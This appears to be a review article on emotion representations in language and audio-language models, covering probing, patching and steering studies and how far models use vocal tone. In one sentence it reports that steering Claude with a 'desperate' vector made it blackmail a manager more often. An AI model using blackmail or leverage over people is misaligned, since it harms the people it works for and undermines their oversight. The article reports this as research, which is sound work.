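To find out whether the models use this information, the researchers used activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. For example, they might save the numbers that a model computes at certain layers for a story about guilt, and insert them while the model processes a story about joy. If the answer changes to "guilt", those numbers affect the answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the output of attention worked best around layers 9 to 11. Layer 9 was also the first where the model attended mainly to emotionally important words at the point where it had to answer.

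The most original part of the study concerns the appraisals. Suppose someone writes that a glass broke at dinner. If another guest knocked it over, she may be annoyed, and if she did it herself, she may feel guilty. Tak and colleagues fitted a vector *v* for each appraisal by predicting people's ratings from the hidden states. Because appraisals overlap, they removed the part of each vector that the other appraisal vectors could reproduce. They added what was left, *z*, to the hidden state *h* at a chosen strength *β*:

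*h + βz / ‖z‖*.

Dividing by the length of *z* means that *β* alone sets the size of the change.

Changing appraisals at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B mostly had the effects expected from psychology. Raising the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it produced more "guilt". Raising pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride", while lowering it produced more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". The same changes had no sensible effect in early layers and almost none in late ones.

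It is unclear what happened when the researchers raised both pleasantness and other people's responsibility. Appraisal theory would predict joy more than pride, since people are usually proud of what they did themselves. The paper's chart caption reports an increase in "joy", but the main text reports an increase in "pride" and none in "joy".

The steering shows that these vectors can change the model's answer, but not that the model normally computes the appraisals before the emotion. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the two may only be correlated inside the model, or that the emotion may influence the appraisals instead. They also steered appraisals in only one model, the smallest of the ten.

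### Passages without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, also questions this research because the descriptions in crowd-enVENT contain phrases such as "I was devastated". A probe that finds sadness in such a passage may have detected only the word "devastated".

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes with no emotion words and no descriptions of anyone's inner state. One describes a kitchen table laid for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a man's photograph beside a small urn. The vignettes cover eight strong emotions, including grief, rage and terror, with three topics for each. Another 96 passages cover the same topics without emotional content. For comparison, Keeman also used 80 passages from the crowd-enVENT dataset, which do contain emotion words.

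The experiment used two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B: a base version trained only to predict text, and a tuned version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used probes first to distinguish emotional from neutral passages, and then to identify which of the eight emotions a passage conveyed.

Keeman scored the probes by AUROC. For the first task, this is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen emotional passage higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the AUROC range for the two versions of each model.

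| Model | Emotional or neutral, without emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.933–0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981–0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987–0.989 |

Keeman concludes that the models use one process to detect that something is emotional and another to identify which emotion it is. The first hardly depends on emotion words, and probes could detect it from the first third of the layers or a little later. The second works better with emotion words, especially in the smallest model.

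To test whether the probes were only separating vivid passages from dull ones, Keeman wrote 24 neutral passages with as much sensory detail as the emotional vignettes. The probe gave the neutral passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes, so vividness isn't a good explanation for the results.

Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. The grief vignettes are about bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, so a probe trained on some of the bereavement vignettes could identify another by its topic. Keeman therefore tested whether vignettes with the same emotion but different topics resembled one another more than they resembled vignettes for other emotions. None of the 48 results was significant after correction for multiple tests. But with only four vignettes per topic, the test was unlikely to detect a real effect,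 so the question remains open.

The wording also affected the hidden states. In four of the six model versions, passages grouped more by source (crowd-enVENT or Keeman) than by emotion.

No independent readers checked the vignettes, so nobody knows how often people would choose the intended emotion. Keeman acknowledges this and plans a follow-up with several clinicians.

### Did the patches carry a particular emotion?

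Keeman also ran causal tests. Switching off attention in layer 9 of the tuned Llama 3.2 1B reduced its accuracy at naming emotions by 52.5% on passages with emotion words and by 91.7% on passages without them. This small model evidently depends much more on attention when the emotion isn't named. In the 8B and 9B models, switching off any single layer reduced accuracy far less.

In another test, Keeman patched hidden states from passages with emotion words into the model's runs on passages without them. Keeman counted 75% to 87.5% of the patches as successful when the two passages conveyed the same emotion, and all of them when the emotions differed. Keeman infers that the patches carried a general signal of emotional importance, which helped the model identify the emotion of the passage without emotion words.

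This conclusion is hard to reconcile with how Keeman describes success, as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the first passage. By that standard, a successful patch from a rage passage into a grief passage would make the model more likely to answer "rage", which would be evidence that the particular emotion did carry over. The patching results also come from only eight pairs of passages with the same emotion and 17 with different ones, so most of the evidence for two separate processes comes from the probes.

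### The same method in six versions of Gemma 2

Sofroniew and colleagues studied one model, which outsiders can't inspect. Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) repeated their method on base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The original stories weren't public, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new ones for the same 171 emotions.

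All six versions had a similar arrangement of emotions. The table shows the share of variation among the vectors that the first component accounts for, and how closely the first two components match people's ratings of 45 emotions.

| Gemma 2 version | Variation on first component | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
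| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Valence accounted for less of the variation in larger models, not more as Hollowell had predicted, although the match with people's valence ratings barely changed. The larger models seem to spread the differences between emotions over more directions.

Arousal appears to match better in the largest model, but that result depends on the choice of layer. In the 2B base model, the correlation was 0.50 at the layer Hollowell chose and 0.66 at the next one, which is close to the 27B model's value. A different rounding rule would have removed most of the apparent effect of size.

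Tuning made little difference to the arrangement. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' view that Claude's emotion vectors come mainly from its first stage of training, on mostly human writing. Claude's later training mostly changed how active the vectors were, making "brooding" and "gloomy" more active, for example, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

### How much of the structure is in the words?

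Hollowell's comparisons with simpler methods help show how much of this structure requires a language model. Before its first layer, a model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token. This list is the same whatever the surrounding text. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these lists alone, and their first component correlated at about 0.5 with people's valence ratings, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 after the model had processed the stories. For arousal, the correlations from the lists alone were 0.13 to 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance. Word choice therefore accounts for much of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, while arousal depends more on how the model combines the words.

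In another comparison, Hollowell used no model, but divided the stories into two sets with different topics and described each emotion only by the words in its stories, ignoring their order. Using these words alone, Hollowell could match an emotion in one set to the same emotion in the other, out of 171 possibilities, about 88% of the time. Leaving out the names of the emotions made no difference. Claude presumably describes an emotion in similar words across topics, for example by giving many of its nervous characters sweaty palms whether they are waiting for a coach or opening a parcel.

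Similar vectors in different models may partly reflect Claude's writing habits, because all the models processed stories Claude wrote. This doesn't undermine the Tylenol test, in which the words stayed the same, or the steering experiments.

### What each experiment used

The table lists the material each study used and the kind of evidence it produced. "Described" means the text mentions outward signs such as a whisper or shaking hands, and "implied" means the reader has to infer the emotion from the situation.

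| Study | Who wrote the material | Emotion named, described or implied | Sound or images | Does the model accept images? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude wrote the stories, and the researchers wrote the test messages | Described and implied | None in the stories or test messages | Yes | Correlational (probes) and causal (steering) |
| Tak and colleagues | Crowdsourced writers | Often named, according to Keeman | None | No | Correlational (probes) and causal (patching and steering) |
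| Keeman | Keeman wrote 96 emotional vignettes, and 80 passages came from crowd-enVENT | Described and implied in the vignettes, named in the other passages | None | No | Correlational (probes) and causal (patching and switching off layers) |
| Hollowell | Claude | Described and implied | None | No | Correlational |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model in the table that accepts images, but the researchers built its emotion vectors entirely from text. They later applied some of the vectors to records of Claude's training tasks, a few of which involved pictures or a computer screen. In one, Claude counted the words in an image over and over, and the "hysterical" vector became active as Claude kept insisting that its answer was final. Claude's repeated checking activated the vector, and the example involved no faces.

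Hollowell also cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues that used the same 171 emotions with two other models. One of them, the tuned version of Gemma 4 E4B, accepts sound and images, but the researchers built its emotion vectors from written stories.

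## Does the gap close when a model can hear and see?

An audio-language model receives encoded sound as well as text, so its input can include the crack in a caller's voice. But the sound passes through several stages before the model answers, and the cue may be lost at any of them. Even if it is preserved, it may not affect the answer.

### How sound enters a language model

Most audio-language models have three parts. An encoder turns each short stretch of the recording into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

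Developers often use Whisper's encoder or build on it. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the projector is a single calculation, *Wx + b*, which turns each list *x* of 1,280 numbers into a list of 4,096. The sincere and sarcastic recordings of "I really love this place!" can now produce different hidden states.

Prosody can get lost at each stage. An encoder trained for transcription learns to identify words, so it may drop any tone of voice that doesn't help with that. A projector could blend tone with other information until the language model can't separate them. The language model has usually been trained on text before it receives any sound, and *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may bias it toward words.

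### Following a whisper through the model

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (*Heard but Not Heeded*, 2026) looked for the stage where models lose information about speaking style. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles: happy, sad, confused, laughing, whispered, carefully enunciated and ordinary. They trained a probe at each layer to identify the style, then tested it on a new speaker. They also asked three models to describe the speaker's tone and sorted the descriptions into categories.

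| Model | Best probe in the encoder | Probe at the last layer | Model's own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | about 79% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| Chroma | 85% | 60% | 23% |

Even Whisper's own encoder, which OpenAI trained for transcription, reached about 83% accuracy across seven speaking styles, where guessing would be right 14% of the time. That kind of training therefore doesn't remove information about speaking style. The projectors kept most of this information too. In Qwen2-Audio, nearly all the loss came after the last layer, when the model had to put the style into words.

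The test somewhat exaggerates this loss because the probes learned the seven labels from examples, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words. Few people would spontaneously call a voice "enunciated". This explanation is less convincing for whispering, which is obvious and has a common name. Qwen2-Audio identified only 1% of the whispers, while Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94%.

Koduru and colleagues attribute this difference to training. The two models have similar encoders and language models, but Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which they think preserved style information in its later layers. Their probes don't quite fit that explanation, since Qwen2-Audio retained slightly more of this information. Speech training may have helped Qwen2.5-Omni use the information, but the two models also differ in other ways.

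The researchers then used a form of mutual information to measure how much each model's descriptions depended on the words and how much on the style. The words accounted for 98% of the combined total in Qwen2-Audio, 84% in Chroma and 27% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the recordings contain far more sentences than styles, which raises all three figures. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the one with laughter.

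### Three ways to get the tone wrong

When a model calls an angry voice neutral, it may have lost the anger before it reached the language model, represented the voice internally as neutral, or represented the anger correctly but failed to use it. These failures look identical in the final answer, so Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, designed a series of tests to separate them.

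They studied four open models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The recordings came from three collections with matched wording:

- In IViE, 72 British speakers read short sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as a statement and as a question.
- CREMA-D supplied 4,348 clips of actors reading the same sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral way.
- VESUS supplied 10,073 clips of ten actors reading more than 250 neutral phrases in the same four ways.

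Testing four models on three collections gives twelve cases. The researchers left out DeSTA on CREMA-D because it had been trained on those recordings, so eleven remained.

Probes first tested whether emotion and intonation reached the language model. In the three models with Whisper-style encoders, both survived the projector. Phi-4 has a different kind of encoder, and its projector preserved intonation but not emotion. Probes on the projector's output identified 54% of the emotions in CREMA-D and 42% in VESUS, no better than probes on the same network with random weights.

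The next test used a "logit lens". A language model's final step turns its last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Peng and Nuchged applied that step to the hidden states of earlier layers, at the point where the answer begins, and compared the scores for words such as "angry" and "neutral". They measured the result by AUROC, as Keeman did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In eight of the eleven cases, the best layer scored between 0.81 and 1.00. In the other three, Phi-4 on both emotion collections and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS, it scored between 0.56 and 0.63.

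### How much of the cue reaches the answer?

To find out whether the models used this information, Peng and Nuchged asked each one about the same sentence in three forms. One was the transcript alone, one was the recording, and one was the transcript with the cue written out, as in "The speaker says (with anger)". They then calculated how far the recording took the model from the first score towards the score with the written cue:

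*recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with written cue − transcript alone)*.

Audio-Flamingo-3 provides a worked case, from an additional collection called ESD-English. Its score was 0.207 with the transcript alone, 0.680 with the recording and 0.991 with the written cue. (The score is the share of clips it labelled correctly for each emotion, averaged over the four emotions.) The recovery is therefore

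(0.680 − 0.207) / (0.991 − 0.207) = 0.473 / 0.784 ≈ 60%.

The table gives the recovery for the eleven main cases.

| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | left out | 59% |

In seven cases, the lens could read the right category from a late layer, but the model's answers were much less accurate than when it had the written cue. In the most extreme case, DeSTA on IViE, the lens separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" to every clip unless the cue was in writing. Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D also had a strong internal signal, but it came close to its written-cue score.

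The written cue is a high standard for comparison because "with anger" gives the model the answer, while a person listening to an ambiguous clip has no such help. In CREMA-D, a collection of clips from 91 actors, raters identified only 40.9% of the emotions from sound alone. A recovery of 48% could therefore be consistent with fairly good performance by human standards.

The hidden states provide better evidence that the models fail to use information they have already encoded. On VESUS, a simple classifier could extract from Audio-Flamingo-3's late hidden states 1.55 of the 2 bits needed to identify the emotion. The model's own answers were right only 57% of the time, averaged over the emotions. Training on labelled clips gave the classifier an advantage, but all its information about the clip it was classifying came from the model's hidden states.

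### Turning up the anger

Peng and Nuchged also steered the hidden state where the answer begins to check that the signal affects the answer. In all 18 contrasts, such as angry against neutral, the answer scores moved in the expected direction. Patching in activations from a recording with the opposite emotion or intonation had a similar effect.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering raised the share of angry CREMA-D clips that the model called angry from 37% to 100%. That rise alone does not show better judgement, because a model that called every voice angry would also reach 100%. Steering can also push neutral clips towards "angry", and at high strengths the model called some of them angry. The researchers therefore describe the effect as a bias in one direction, not a return to correct judgement. DeSTA still answered "statement" every time, even at the highest steering strength they tried.

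They also broke the hidden states into tens of thousands of simpler features and found that fewer than about a hundred accounted for most of the effect on the answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio-Flamingo-3, some of the most influential features rose and fell with the loudness of the CREMA-D recordings. So the emotion signal is connected to the voice, which an experiment with written stories can't show.

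All this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same tests on commercial models, but they can check whether those models' answers match the emotion in the speaker's voice.

### When the words are neutral

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues reported tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models. In some recordings, actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. Gemini identified 35% of the emotions from sound alone and 42% when it also had the transcript, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

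Adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 34% to 20%, even though the model still had the recording. A transcript of "It's eleven o'clock" doesn't show the speaker's emotion, and the models tended to answer "neutral" when the words were neutral. The extra text seems to have made the model rely less on the sound.

Gemini's 42% isn't obviously poor, since the test includes recordings from CREMA-D, and people also find the emotions in those voices hard to identify. Its 16% on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds is more worrying, because always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 33%. The best models reached only 23% on these sounds.

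### When the words and the voice disagree

Xiong, Qi and colleagues published a harsher test, *DEAF*, in March 2026. They gave models synthetic speech, such as happy words read in a sad tone, and asked for "the emotional tone of the speaker's voice". Guessing among the four tones would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Words contradict the voice | A misleading note also supports the words |
|---|---|---|
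| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Scores this far below guessing mean that the models consistently chose another answer, mostly the one the words suggested. The newer Gemini did worse than the older one. Xiong and colleagues report that human listeners could still identify the tones, so the synthetic voices weren't simply unclear. Several models also did much better when asked about the speaker's sex or age. One of them, SALMONN, was right 73% of the time even when the words suggested a different kind of speaker, but only 10% of the time on emotion, so it evidently received usable sound.

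Qwen2.5-Omni's sensitivity to whispers and laughter is consistent with this, because a model may use tone when the words leave the emotion unclear and still follow the words when they name or strongly imply one. Words influence human listeners too, but research cited in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) suggests that the voice often influences them more.

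The right answer can also be less clear than these tests assume. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) found that existing systems lose accuracy when tone and words conflict. One of its examples is a soldier recording a last message to his parents before a suicide mission. His words are loving, but his voice trembles with terror. The label for his voice is fear, but a model that detected only love would still be right about part of what he feels.

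### Does adding the sound help a newer commercial model?

Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 in June 2026, with and without the recording. They used eNTERFACE, a collection of acted sentences written to express particular emotions, and MELD, a collection of lines from the television series *Friends*. For each collection, they tried a short prompt and a longer one with advice on resolving conflicts between words and voice.

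| Recordings | Prompt | Transcript only | Transcript and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | Short | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| eNTERFACE | With advice | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| MELD | Short | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| MELD | With advice | 60.6% | 54.0% |

Adding sound improved the model's results on the acted sentences by 2.6 percentage points, but the eNTERFACE test set is so small that this is only three or four clips. On *Friends*, sound made the model slightly worse with the short prompt and clearly worse with the advice. The model still had the transcript, so the problem was how it combined the words with the sound. It was also given each line by itself, though a line from *Friends* depends on what another character has just said.

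The researchers wanted to know whether disagreement between words and voice causes such errors in ordinary recordings. They used a dictionary of human ratings to estimate the pleasantness, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) of the words. A program estimated the same three qualities from the sound, and the researchers used the distance between the two sets of estimates as a mismatch score. These scores correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements of mismatch.

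When gpt-audio-1.5 received the sound, it made more errors when the mismatch was larger, on both collections and on CMU-MOSEI, a set of opinions from online videos. The effect was modest. On *Friends*, an increase of one standard deviation in mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15%, which would raise an error rate of 42% to about 45%.

Jing and Laban attribute this to the difficulty of combining two channels that disagree. That explanation fits the results on eNTERFACE, where mismatch was associated with fewer errors when the model had only the transcript. It fits CMU-MOSEI less well, because mismatch raised the odds of an error by 22% without the sound and 20% with it. Some clips with a large mismatch may be hard to understand from the words alone, for instance because a cheerful phrase is a joke.

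### Neurons for anger, or for angry words?

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for neurons that influence how a model judges emotion. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes between attention steps. They played emotional speech to Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and counted how often each neuron was active for each emotion in the clips that the model had labelled correctly.

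Their most selective method measures a neuron's margin, which is how much more often it is active for its top emotion than for the runner-up. For example, a neuron active 60% of the time for angry speech, 25% for sad speech and less for any other emotion would have a margin of 35 percentage points for anger. The researchers picked the 0.5% of neurons with the largest margins for each emotion and set them to zero.

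Switching off the neurons selected for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 12 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy on other emotions changed by less than 2 points on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Amplifying the selected neurons moved answers towards their emotion, but raised accuracy on it by only 2 to 3 points. This is good evidence that these neurons help determine the model's answers about particular emotions.

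These tests don't show that the neurons respond to the voice. The recordings came from acted conversations, *Friends* and podcasts, where angry people tend to say angry things, so a neuron that reacts to the words "I hate you" would pass all of them. Running the same experiment on the matched sentences that Peng and Nuchged used would show how many of the neurons still distinguish the emotions.

A follow-up by Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, covered 12 languages. The emotion neurons they found separately for each language hardly overlapped, possibly because many of them react to words. But people also express emotion in somewhat different tones from one language to another, and a selection of so few neurons can vary by chance. When the researchers combined evidence from several languages, they found neurons with similar effects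 across them.

### Writing the prosody down

If language models use text better than sound, one solution is to turn prosody into something like text. *PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this for every word. The ProsodyLM model receives the transcript of a sentence, then a list of the same words, each followed by five numbers: the average length of the word's sounds, its pitch range, its middle pitch, the slope of its pitch and its energy. The list also includes the pauses between words.

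Each number has 512 possible values, or 9 bits, so the five together can hold up to 45 bits per word. A high energy value means the word was loud, and a language model can learn values like this much more easily than the abstract codes that most speech systems use. Qian and colleagues trained a text model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks to predict such sequences.

Qian and colleagues had ProsodyLM read lines of dialogue followed by phrases like "He said in a high voice" or "in a low voice". The pitch difference between its two readings was more than three times as large as that of the best alternative trained on the same audiobooks. GPT-4o, which had far more training, produced a difference about six times larger than ProsodyLM's. Qian and colleagues also report that ProsodyLM recognised emotion and stress in speech without training on those tasks.

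None of the five numbers describes timbre, the quality that Banse and Scherer found most useful for telling emotions apart, so a thin voice and a bright one could look the same. Laughter and sighs aren't words, and the numbers don't capture them either, except perhaps as a pause. The language model can't recover this missing information afterwards.

A simpler method is to add only the name of the speaker's emotion to the transcript. In *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), Jeong, Na and colleagues had 30 Korean students talk to a virtual-reality character driven by GPT-4.1, which received no audio. A separate program classified the emotion in the student's voice and added a label, such as "[Angry]", to the transcript. The students mostly spoke neutral lines while acting happy, sad or angry. Of the 30, 28 said they would rather use this version in future than one that received only the transcript.

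The program recognised more than 90% of the happy and sad voices but only 19% of the angry ones, perhaps because it had learned from English speech. GPT-4.1 couldn't hear the voices, so it couldn't use them to correct a wrong label. The students may also have preferred the version with labels for its warmth rather than its accuracy, since it used many more sympathetic phrases. Testing a third version with the same instructions but random labels would help to separate these explanations.

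### Faces in photographs and video

These experiments leave out the face, even when their material comes from video. Jing and Laban, for example, gave gpt-audio-1.5 the words and voices from *Friends* without the picture. Some research suggests that adding the picture would cause similar problems. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which models given both text and images often relied on the text and ignored the image. Jing and Laban cite a test by Wang and Wu in which conflicting signals made multimodal language models much less accurate.

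How well a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares with people at recognizing emotion depends heavily on how the correct answer is defined. For posed photographs, the correct answer is usually the emotion an actor was told to show, so a model could do very well by learning standard combinations, such as lowered brows and tight lips for anger. The same approach would often fail on spontaneous video labeled with the emotions people reported feeling, because people usually don't make the predicted face. A model that beat people on posed photographs might just be better at recognizing the standard faces.

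Video adds timing only if the model receives enough frames. A model that accepts images but not video, such as GPT-6 Astra, has to receive a clip as separate frames. If the frames are a second apart, a forced smile that lasts half a second can fall between them. The most useful comparison would give people and models the same clips as single frames, silent video and video with sound, then score their answers against both the speakers' reports of what they felt and observers' judgements. This would show whether a model fails because its input lacks the cue or because it uses the cue poorly.

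### A microphone is not a heartbeat

With a microphone and a camera, a chatbot could pick up the shaking voice and hands of the driver who nearly hit the lorry. It still wouldn't have any signals from a body of its own, and many theories of emotion treat such signals as central.

Engineers could also add internal sensors. A robot can measure its battery charge, its temperature and the strain on its joints, and a program could learn that some readings tend to come before a breakdown. This is closer to Damasio's somatic markers than anything a camera provides. But Barrett and Prinz both think that a creature's perception of its own body serves to protect that creature.

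A phone monitors its battery and shuts down before the charge runs out. Few people would call that fear, even if the phone had a better microphone. They would want a reason to think running out of power was bad for the phone, not just for its owner.

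## What do emotion representations found with text show about non-verbal understanding?

Sofroniew and colleagues built Claude's "afraid" vector from written stories, and it activated when a message described someone breaking into the sender's flat. This result could be good evidence that Claude understands fear and still be no evidence that it would recognise fear in a trembling voice.

### Six claims about fear

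The table lists six claims, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How far text experiments reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept of fear | One direction responds to fear across many topics and wordings | Most of the way |
| The representation responds to a described situation | The response grows when only the danger in the text changes | All the way, as in the Tylenol test |
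| The representation responds to a described cue | The response grows when "a steady voice" becomes "a shaking voice" | Part of the way, because most stories describe cues and situations together |
| The representation responds to the cue itself | The response differs between a calm and a frightened recording of the same words, or between two faces | Nowhere, because the input has no sound or picture |
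| The representation plays the part that appraisal plays in a person | It reflects what an event means for the model's own goals, and changes what the model does | Part of the way, through steering |
| The model feels fear | Nobody agrees on a test | Nowhere |

The evidence about described cues is weaker than it looks. In Claude's "nervous" story, the player with sweaty palms is also waiting outside the coach's office, so a vector built from such stories could depend mostly on the waiting. Researchers could check this by comparing "She read the letter aloud in a steady voice" with "She read the letter aloud in a shaking voice". The experiment would be cheap and wouldn't need audio.

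Evidence for a stronger claim doesn't always support the weaker ones. A person who is deaf and blind can be terrified without ever having seen or heard fear in anyone else, and a model could similarly have something like appraisal but be unable to detect a tremor in a voice. Steering with the "desperate" vector made Claude blackmail a manager more often, which is some evidence that the vector works like an appraisal but no evidence that Claude could hear desperation.

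The steering results are incomplete even as evidence about appraisal. A person's appraisal of danger concerns her own safety and usually changes her body. On Prinz's theory, her fear is a perception of that change. The experiments show effects on Claude's choices and writing, which are only part of what an appraisal affects in a person.

### What the researchers say about bodies

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and depends on emotion concepts inside the model. They stress that these "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". They add that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in the human brain, and that they found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity.

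The researchers note that the same method could produce vectors for many other concepts, including physical soreness and hunger, which "do not readily apply to a language model". A "hungry" vector might respond to a story about a missed lunch, and adding it might make a model write about food, but neither would show that the model needed to eat. Likewise, a fear vector built this way isn't evidence that the model has a pounding heart or anything that serves the same function.

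### The vocabulary can give the emotion away

Claude's instructions for the stories banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much the remaining words reveal. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, so "sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He represented each story by the average of its words' lists, which ignores word order and context.

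The original stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that another model had written from the same prompt. The averages identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time on topics he hadn't used to build the emotion directions, compared with 8% for random guessing. Directions built only from the names of the emotions were still right 28% to 33% of the time.

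He also tested comments written by people, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. Banning the word "desperate" therefore removes very little information about the emotion if the story still mentions an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Hollowell's vectors from the models' stored token lists also support this, because they matched people's valence ratings moderately well before any layer had processed the stories.

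This especially affects conclusions about non-verbal cues. A vector may respond to "whisper" because the word often appears near words about fear. A recording of a whisper doesn't contain the word "whisper", so the association can't help a model detect the sound.

Some of Barenholtz's results suggest that language models rely on more than word associations, and he doesn't claim otherwise. In a comparison based on a study of pain, his averages separated painful situations from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, not far below the 0.91 to 1.00 of 25 language models. But the averages were poor at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all the language models could do.

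He also says that his method can't test the messages in which only a number changes, such as the Tylenol dose, and that it doesn't cover the steering results. His criticism therefore doesn't affect the best evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts, but it does weaken the finding that a probe can identify an emotion in a story that doesn't name it.

### Who decided that the story was about fear?

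Claude wrote each story to convey an assigned emotion, but a reader might see a different one in it, and so might Claude.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, had Qwen3-VL write about 1,200 stories for each of six emotions. For one analysis, they kept only the stories whose emotion the same model could name, then cut every emotion to the size of the smallest group, which was 82 stories. So for at least one emotion, Qwen3-VL named the intended emotion in only about 7% of its own stories. The stories may have been unclear, or the model may have been bad at naming that emotion, but either way the label is an unreliable guide to what the model represents while reading.

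Selecting the recognisable stories also changed the results. With stories by another model, Qwen3-Max, the correlation between the vectors' second component and human arousal ratings rose from 0.25–0.30 to 0.77–0.83. With Qwen3-VL's own stories, it fell from 0.78–0.81 to 0.59–0.66. Such large swings are not surprising with only six emotions, but they are a reason to distrust any single set of stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben and colleagues' study of two open models, tested each model on stories by both. According to Xing and colleagues, the match with arousal depended more on the choice of stories than the match with valence did.

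Using text written by people avoids part of this problem. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes eight emotion directions built from 7,417 comments in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled by readers. But the labels reflect what readers thought the writer felt, so they can miss fear that the writer hid.

Photographs have the same difficulty. Xing and colleagues built a "disgust" vector from each of two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and looked at the 50 test faces that best matched each vector. In Qwen3-VL, 40 of the 50 AffectNet faces were labeled "disgust", compared with 4 of the 50 RAF-DB faces. Another 23 of the RAF-DB faces were labeled "happiness" and 22 "neutral". If a text-derived disgust vector failed to match the faces in RAF-DB, the cause could easily be the collection rather than the model.

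### Pressing the test button

Steering a model with an emotion vector doesn't show that the model can detect that emotion in its input, just as pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the alarm can ring but not that it can detect smoke. Adding an "afraid" vector can make a model talk about fear whatever its input contains, because the vector acts on a stage between the input and the answer.

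To show that a model detects an emotional cue, researchers have to change the input and see whether the emotion vector responds. They have done this with written dangers, such as the rising Tylenol dose. For a voice, they would have to play the model recordings of a frightened speaker and a calm one. A model could represent the concept of fear very well, including the fact that frightened people tremble, and still respond the same way to both recordings.

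An emotion representation that responded to the voice wouldn't be enough to show non-verbal understanding either, because models can encode information without using it, as Peng and Nuchged found with emotion and intonation.

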